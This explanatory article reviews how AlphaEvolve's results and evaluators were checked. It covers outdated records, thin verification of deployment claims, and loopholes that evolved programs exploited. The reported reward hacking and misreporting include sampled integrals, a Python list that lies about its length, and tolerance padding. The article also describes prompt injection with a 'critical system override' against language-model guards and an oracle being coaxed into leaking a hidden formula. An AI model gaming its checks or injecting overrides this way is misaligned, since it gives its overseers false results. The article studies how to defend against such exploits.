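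Georgiev and colleagues then tried another kind of function that the earlier work had also used. AlphaEvolve matched 0.32831 and eventually reached 0.321591, which was still worse than the unpublished result. They experimented with a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. Neither evaluator could have detected the mistake about the record, because it was unrelated to the function.

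An evaluator can check validity from the function or the list of points alone, but checking novelty would require a complete list of relevant results, including unpublished ones and those stated in different terms. The evaluator can compare a score only with the record it was given. If that record is out of date, the evaluator may wrongly report a new one.

A valid construction also stays valid after someone beats its record. On another problem, where larger values are better, AlphaEvolve raised a bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with a different method, and AlphaEvolve later reached 0.961 in a longer run. For multiplying 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 matrices, another group found a 90-multiplication method at about the same time as Novikov and colleagues.

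In their announcement, Novikov and colleagues say that, "to the best of our knowledge", AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions on about 75% of more than 50 problems. They don't repeat this caveat for the 20% on which they report an improvement, although an overlooked result would matter more there.

Yang and colleagues handle this more carefully. Their main theorem states only that the arrangements exist. A separate catalogue lists the previous records they used for comparison and dates the comparison to 24 to 27 September 2026. If someone finds a record they overlooked, they will need to correct the catalogue but not the theorem.

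A new record may not be important. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, pointed out that raising the kissing-number record from 592 to 593 spheres closed only 0.36% of the gap to the upper bound. He thought the more theoretical methods in earlier work on kissing numbers were probably more interesting and more likely to lead to further progress. He also asked the team to publish the problems on which AlphaEvolve had failed to set a record. Georgiev and colleagues later described all 67 problems they had tried, including those where AlphaEvolve did worse than earlier methods.

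### Deployments reported in 2026

Davis found the engineering results impressive but wrote that Google had published too little for him to evaluate them in depth. In a May 2026 report on later uses of AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues give many more results but say almost nothing about how they were verified.

For example, they report that the delivery company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4% and saves more than 15,000 kilometres a year. They don't say whether the 10.4% comes from the routes used in the search or from new ones, or whether the company measured or estimated the distance saved. They also report that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality, but they don't say how Klarna measured quality.

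For some tasks, software can check each output before anyone uses it. Google had trained a neural network to propose settings for electricity grids, and AlphaEvolve helped raise the share of proposals that satisfy the problem's constraints from 14% to over 88%. Software can test each proposal against those constraints, and those that fail, less than 12%, need further processing.

AlphaEvolve also generated circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. Researchers ran these circuits in experiments on the processor, but the report doesn't specify whether the tenfold reduction was measured in those experiments or calculated.

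Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, says the company has also built a "counterintuitive" AlphaEvolve circuit design into its next generation of TPUs. The report doesn't describe how this design was verified either. An engineer can see fairly easily why a spare bit is safe to remove, but a design that looks wrong to experts is much harder to check by reading, so a formal proof would be more valuable for it.

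## AlphaEvolve, 2025 and 2026: flawed evaluators and their repair

If an evaluator has a loophole, AlphaEvolve may spend days improving programs that exploit it. A check after the search can reject the wrong result, but the computation has already been wasted. Georgiev and colleagues describe several such loopholes in their work on 67 mathematical problems, how they fixed them, and some precautions they took in advance.

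On most of these problems, each evolved program had a fixed time to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. It could try millions of objects in that time, so it was likely to encounter even a rare flaw in the scoring.

### Impossible and surprising scores

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges. One of the 67 problems asks how few triangles a large graph can have when it contains a given share of all possible edges. Mathematicians already knew the answer, so the problem served as a test. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 lists of numbers, each representing a graph. The evaluator plotted each graph's triangle density against its edge density, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave better scores for smaller areas under those lines.

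Georgiev and colleagues realised their mistake when AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under the proven minimum curve. That curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two of its points can pass below it. For example, a graph with half of all possible edges can be triangle-free, and one with two-thirds of them can have a triangle density as low as 2/9. At an edge density of 0.6, the line between these points is at 0.133, but the true minimum is about 0.142. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

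The repair used two facts: removing edges never adds triangles, and adding edges raises the triangle density by at most three times the increase in edge density. The new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, then measured the area under all of these lines. In the example, at an edge density of 0.6, the right-hand point now gives a limit of 0.222 and the left-hand point gives 0.3, both safely above the true minimum. With this score, AlphaEvolve's points converged to the correct curve.

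The evaluator for the first problem the team tried had a loophole in its numerical integration. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals in the score. AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed a highly irregular function that scored above 0.411, which mathematicians had proved impossible.

Suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a function between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at ten points. If the function equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else, the evaluator estimates an area of 1, although the real area is 0.

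The team didn't repair this evaluator. They write that they would now allow only step functions with fixed-width steps, which had worked well on related problems. A computer can integrate such functions by simple addition, leaving nothing between the sample points to exploit.

A surprising score can also reveal a mistake in the researchers' own analysis. On a problem about polynomials whose roots sum to zero, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which parameter values made a certain inequality always true. They used AlphaEvolve to search for counterexamples at all other values, but it found none for some of them. Part of the supposed boundary relied on roots that were all real and equal in size, and an odd number of such roots can't sum to zero, just as five numbers that are each 1 or −1 can't. The researchers proposed two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later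 proved.

### Conditions checked at only some points

Many mathematical conditions, such as a function never being negative, must hold at infinitely many points. An evaluator that tests only finitely many points leaves the rest unchecked, and Georgiev and colleagues list this among the flaws that AlphaEvolve exploited.

One of their problems shows how large the gaps can be. It concerns polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1, and one aim is to minimize the polynomial's largest absolute value on the unit circle (the complex numbers at distance 1 from zero). The polynomial 1 + z + z² − z³ has an absolute value of exactly 2 at the four points 1, i, −1 and −i, the best conceivable result for a polynomial of this length. An evaluator that checked only those points would give it a perfect score, but between them the absolute value rises to about 2.66.

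To save time, the researchers checked polynomials at a limited number of points during the search, then rechecked the finished ones at more points. A finer grid still leaves gaps, so a proof would also need a bound on how much the polynomial can change between neighbouring points.

Sampling is safer when a missed point can only lower the score. The team also used AlphaEvolve to look for a counterexample to a conjecture about the critical points of a polynomial, where its derivative is zero, but found none. A counterexample would need a point in a certain region that lay more than 1 unit from every critical point. The evaluator checked only some points in the region, so it could have missed a counterexample, but it couldn't have reported a false one except through rounding errors.

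The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can go around a corner in a corridor. The team also tried a three-dimensional version with two turns. Each program produced a path, and the evaluator started with a shape that filled the corridor and cut away everything that would hit a wall along that path. If the gaps in time between the checked positions had been too large, part of the shape could have passed through a wall between two of them.

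Georgiev and colleagues therefore divided the path into very small movements and counted only the small cells that certainly stayed inside the corridor throughout. They avoided standard geometry software because it was slow and its errors built up over thousands of operations. Their method guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, and their best estimate was 1.84. They estimated the volumes of two earlier designs at 1.74 and 1.77, so the new shape appears to be larger even at its guaranteed minimum.

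They also took precautions against several other exploits, though they don't say whether each of these had actually occurred.

| Problem | What programs might exploit | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite cylinders that all touch one another | Rounding errors when two cylinders are nearly parallel | All contacts had to lie within a cube with sides of 100 |
| A convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance | Corners placed extremely close together or far apart | Fix the polygon's width and divide the error by the square of its shortest side |
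| As many points as possible on a given number of lines | Decimal arithmetic can't settle whether a point is exactly on a line | Use only points with whole-number coordinates and lines described by fractions |
| Points that don't form a convex polygon with a given number of corners | Points that nearly coincide, or three that are nearly in line | Give such arrangements a score of minus infinity |

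The precaution in the third evaluator could also exclude good answers, because some arrangements of points and lines don't exist on a whole-number grid.

### Evaluators that call a language model

Georgiev and colleagues also tried two games in which the evolved programs could question a language model. In the first, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It incurred a small penalty each time it evaluated the function at a point or questioned an "oracle", a model that was given the function and instructed not to reveal it. The team tested each program on about a hundred functions, so they could afford only a very cheap model as the oracle.

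At first the programs sent the oracle sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later they sent questions phrased so that the oracle would sometimes repeat the function's formula in its answer. The best programs were the ones that got it to do this most quickly. The team then restricted the oracle to "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". This stopped the oracle from revealing the formula, but the cheap model still got many answers wrong, especially about complicated functions.

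The second game was a logic puzzle with three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions of three guards. One guard always told the truth, another always lied, and the third told the truth only about the prize behind door A. Cheap language models played the guards. The score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time. It won only $83 on average, because the models couldn't reliably answer questions such as what they would say if asked something else. AlphaEvolve first tried clearer wording, then prompt injection, which means writing text that overrides a model's instructions. The final version, which contained a "critical system override" and instructions for the guard to answer truthfully from then on, won $110 every time.

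The evaluator had given a low score to a correct solution and a perfect score to a program that avoided the puzzle. The researchers could see what had happened because the questions and AlphaEvolve's notes were in plain English. They don't report a repair. One option would be to require questions in a formal language, so that ordinary code could work out each guard's answer from the rules.

### One program for many sizes

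Searching for the best object of one size does not give a general rule. For some problems, Georgiev and colleagues instead asked for a program that builds a good object of any given size n. As with the Kakeya sets, they averaged the score over many sizes, so a program that worked at only a few sizes scored poorly.

They used this method on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. A simple construction uses 2n − 2 tiles, but the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. For the 2025 × 2025 grid in the original question, the construction uses 4,048 tiles and the minimum is 2,112.

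The evaluator scored only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found a method that was optimal for every perfect square, such as 25, 36 and 2025, but gave inconsistent results for other values of n. The researchers point out that the best construction for perfect squares is not quite the same as the best construction for all n. Testing only a handful of perfect squares afterwards would not have revealed the problem.

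A similar weakness appeared when the researchers asked AlphaEvolve to arrange n thin triangles to cover as little area as possible. A known construction works when n is a power of two. AlphaEvolve extended it to other values of n, but a plot of the results showed jumps near the powers of two. When n was one more than a power of two, the program put the extra triangle far from the others. The researchers prompted AlphaEvolve to pack the triangles more tightly, and the jumps became smaller.

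A general formula found by AlphaEvolve can also include corrections that suit the evaluator but have no mathematical purpose. As a test, the team gave AlphaEvolve the problem of stacking n blocks so that they extend as far as possible over the edge of a table. The maximum overhang is known to be ½(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) block widths. AlphaEvolve found the right formula within a few steps, but its program also subtracted twice the evaluator's rounding tolerance from every position, which kept the stack safely within the evaluator's limits.

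When the researchers wanted a general rule, they found that prompting the model with earlier solutions for only small values of n encouraged more basic ideas than giving it a large set of examples.

Even testing a wide range of sizes can mislead if a pattern changes very slowly. In one problem, AlphaEvolve looked for a set of N numbers with few distinct sums and few distinct products modulo a prime p, where N was about the square root of p. In a standard construction, the larger of these two counts is roughly N^1.5. With primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve achieved a slightly smaller count.

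After analysing the program, Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the improvement was an effect of small numbers. The construction resembled a known one whose exponent rises slowly towards 2 as N grows. In an invented example, an exponent of 2 − 1.2/ln(ln N) would be about 1.49 for N = 31,623 (the square root of a billion) but 1.78 for N = 10¹⁰⁰, a set size no evaluator could have tested.

### From a pattern to a proof

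Showing that a construction works at every size requires a proof. Georgiev and colleagues explain that AlphaProof could handle the proof for three-dimensional Kakeya sets because the argument was long but fairly elementary and Lean's library already contained the mathematics it needed. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves, and they had to check it by hand.

On a related problem about Nikodym sets, the evolved program gave researchers a starting point. In a Nikodym set, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is again to make the set small. AlphaEvolve's first promising construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The researchers simplified the surfaces by hand, added some probabilistic ideas and found a better construction. Terence Tao, one of the team, wrote up the proof in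 a separate paper.

Another of Tao's papers grew out of a problem about the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that handled hundreds of versions of the problem at once, and the program's solutions looked like bell curves made of separate points. This suggested a general lower bound, which the researchers then proved. They guessed the matching upper bound and proved it with existing methods. The evolved solutions didn't need to be exactly optimal, since the theorem depends only on the later proof.

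### Progress in the score but not in the mathematics

Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, spent nine months developing an interface with experts inside the company. They then gave it to 11 outside mathematicians, who created more than 2,300 experiments in three months.

Work with the internal experts revealed a problem called "meaningless progress", in which the score rises but the solution doesn't really improve. Sometimes the gains are due to chance. In other cases, a program returns an unexpected type of data, which the evaluator scores as a very good answer.

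One of the external mathematicians saw a program that defined its own kind of list and changed the meaning of its length. A few lines of Python are enough for this:

```
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000
```

Suppose the score is the number of valid points, and the evaluator counts them with Python's `len` function. A list of this kind that holds ten points will score a million. Checking that the answer is a list doesn't help, because a `Points` object also counts as a list in Python. A better evaluator would copy the items into an ordinary list and count those.

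The interface had two defences against such exploits. Users could run a short test in a sandbox before starting an experiment, and a language model checked the setup for known loopholes. Bäuerle and colleagues found that the language model's check caught common problems, but exploits often appeared later. They don't report how many experiments were affected or compare experiments with and without these defences.

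To diagnose problems, the mathematicians looked at pictures of the objects the programs had built and checked whether the score was rising by more than chance or rounding could explain. They rarely relied on reading the programs, which could be more than 1,000 lines long. One participant started with short experiments, corrected the setup and only then began runs that lasted several days.

### A fast verifier for the search and a slow one for the theorem

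AlphaEvolve can also write part of its own evaluator. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used it this way in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* while studying MAX-k-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into k groups so that as many edges as possible join different groups. They wanted to prove that even getting close to the best division is hard. Such proofs use gadgets, small graphs that translate one equation into a piece of the MAX-k-CUT problem, and a better gadget can give a stronger theorem.

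To score a gadget, a simple verifier must check every way of dividing its points into groups. There are about 4.8 million ways (3¹⁴) to divide 14 points into three groups, and about 275 billion (4¹⁹) to divide 19 points into four.

Nagda and colleagues therefore had AlphaEvolve speed up the verifier first. They tested each version on artificial graphs from 20 random models and scored it by the largest graph size it could handle in an average of one second.

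The main danger was that AlphaEvolve would find a verifier that was very fast but wrong. To prevent this, the researchers compared each verifier's answers with the correct ones on the artificial graphs and had a separate language model judge whether the code was right. Either check alone let wrong verifiers through, but the researchers inspected the code themselves and found the two together sufficient.

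For larger graphs, the simple verifier was too slow to supply the correct answers, so the researchers used earlier evolved verifiers that had already passed both checks. If one of those had an unnoticed error, the next verifier could have been checked against a wrong answer.

The final verifiers were about 10,000 times as fast as the simple ones. The verifier for four groups used branch and bound, a method that builds up a division point by point and abandons it once it can't beat the best division found so far. This verifier took about a second to test a 19-point gadget. At a ten-thousandth of that speed, the test would have taken nearly three hours, and testing 1,000 such gadgets on one machine almost four months.

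The fast verifiers guided the search, but Nagda and colleagues checked the final gadgets again with a brute-force program that went through every case, so the theorems don't depend on the fast verifiers. This check would have exposed a bad gadget that a fast verifier had scored too high. The search might have permanently lost a good gadget that was scored too low, but the published theorems would still be true.

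With four groups, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 98.7% of the best possible number of edges unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The previous figure was 98.83%. For three groups, the new figure of 96.49% was weaker than the best known result, about 94.1%. The researchers also improved a similar bound for the travelling salesman problem, from 117/116 to 111/110. A carefully written brute-force verifier took only about a second for that work, so they did not need to evolve a faster one.

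They avoided slow verification in another way when they searched for graphs with a large cut, meaning a division of the points into two groups with many edges between them. Finding a graph's largest cut takes exponential time, so they had each program supply a cut along with the graph. The evaluator only had to confirm that the graph met the other conditions and count the edges across the cut. The count can underestimate the largest cut but never overestimate it. The same approach worked for graphs with a large independent set, a set of points with no edges between them. One of those graphs had 163 points, while earlier work had stopped at 12.

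A fast and exact evaluator doesn't guarantee success, though. Nagda and colleagues also looked for a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows and columns, a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Checking one takes only about 223,000 simple operations. AlphaEvolve couldn't find one, or even reproduce a known matrix of size 428.

### Google Cloud's three tiers and partial credit

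Under Google Cloud's 2026 guidance, a program that fails validation gets a large penalty, while one that fails some of the verification tests gets credit for those it passes.

Google Cloud's suggested penalty varies from page to page. Its advice on implementing evaluators gives −10,000 and −100,000 as examples, but elsewhere it suggests minus one trillion. Any penalty works as long as no working program can score lower. The smaller penalties can fail this test when the score is minus the running time in milliseconds, an example from Google Cloud's advice on choosing a target. On that scale, a correct program that takes 20 seconds scores −20,000, which is worse than a penalty of −10,000.

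Partial credit is harder to get right. Suppose the aim is to find the largest number in a list as quickly as possible, and verification consists of five tests:

- 3, 1, 2 (correct answer 3)
- 5 (correct answer 5)
- 2, 2 (correct answer 2)
- 0, 7 (correct answer 7)
- −4, −9 (correct answer −4)

One program tracks the largest number so far in the list, starting from 0. It passes four of the five tests and fails the last, where it returns 0. The program is worth keeping because starting from the first number in the list instead would fix it. Partial credit gives it a score of 0.8, while a strict pass-or-fail test would score it the same as a program that fails everything.

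But a program that returns the first number in the list also passes four of the five tests, so it gets the same 0.8 even though its method is far from correct. Partial credit measures how many tests a program passes, which may be a poor measure of how close it is to being right.

Wrong programs are often faster than correct ones. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore a penalty if doing so still raises the score, and advises increasing the penalty substantially if that happens. Each score in the table is an invented speed, relative to a correct program, minus a penalty for the share of tests failed.

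| Program | Tests passed | Speed | Speed − 10 × share failed | Speed − 1,000 × share failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every number | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checks every number, starting from 0 | 4 of 5 | 1 | −1 | −199 |
| Returns the first number | 4 of 5 | 50 | 48 | −150 |
| Returns the larger of the first and last numbers | 5 of 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With the small penalty, the program that returns the first number scores highest. With the large penalty, it scores well below the correct program but still above the program that needs only a small repair, because it is faster than that program. Giving no credit for speed until a program passes every test would at least give the two incorrect programs equal scores.

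The last program is also wrong, since it returns 2 for the list 1, 9, 2. But it passes all five tests, so it isn't penalized, and it beats the correct program even if the evaluator requires a perfect result. Only a different test can expose it. Suppose the final check compares it with a trusted program on lists of ten different numbers in random order. It will be right only when the largest number is at one end of the list, which happens a fifth of the time, so its chance of getting 20 such lists right is about one in 100 trillion.

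This example supports combining partial credit with penalties and a strict final check. The penalties keep programs with known faults from winning. The final check is needed for faults that the search tests don't reveal, which would be a problem even without partial credit.

Google Cloud recommends testing the winning programs on held-out data after the experiment. It also suggests running each program twice on the same input to catch random behaviour, keeping the scoring code in a file the model can't see, and being suspicious of programs that finish within microseconds. The program that looks only at the two ends of a list would pass the test on held-out data, but its speed on very long lists might reveal the flaw.

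All of this is guidance, and Google Cloud publishes no experiment comparing partial credit with a strict gate, or large penalties with small ones. Users' experience gives some support for partial credit. Bäuerle and colleagues quote a conversation about a geometry problem on which AlphaEvolve had stopped improving because it got no credit for coming close. A mathematician considered rewarding solutions that handled most of the edges, but worried that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the team suggested a high penalty for each missing edge, so that AlphaEvolve could explore incomplete solutions but still prefer complete ones.

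Georgiev and colleagues used both kinds of scoring. For the touching cylinders, they found that a score based on distances worked better and faster than counting contacts would have, though they give no figures. But partial credit is evidently not always necessary. When they packed squares into a larger square, any overlap scored minus infinity, and AlphaEvolve still matched the best known results for seven different numbers of squares, the largest being 50. It failed to match them for some larger numbers.

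In one of their problems, the score gave partial credit, but an invalid answer could never beat a valid one. The task was to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to N so that the product of any two, plus one, is divisible by a square larger than 1. For example, 7 and 32 can go together because 7 × 32 + 1 = 225 = 15². The score was the share of the N numbers chosen, minus one point for every pair that broke the rule.

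With N = 1,000, a valid set of 40 numbers scores 0.04, while a set of 60 with one bad pair scores 0.06 − 1 = −0.94. A set with one bad pair still scores higher than a similar set with ten, so AlphaEvolve can improve an invalid set step by step. But the share cannot exceed 1, so a set with a bad pair cannot have a positive score. A speed score has no such upper limit unless the user sets one.
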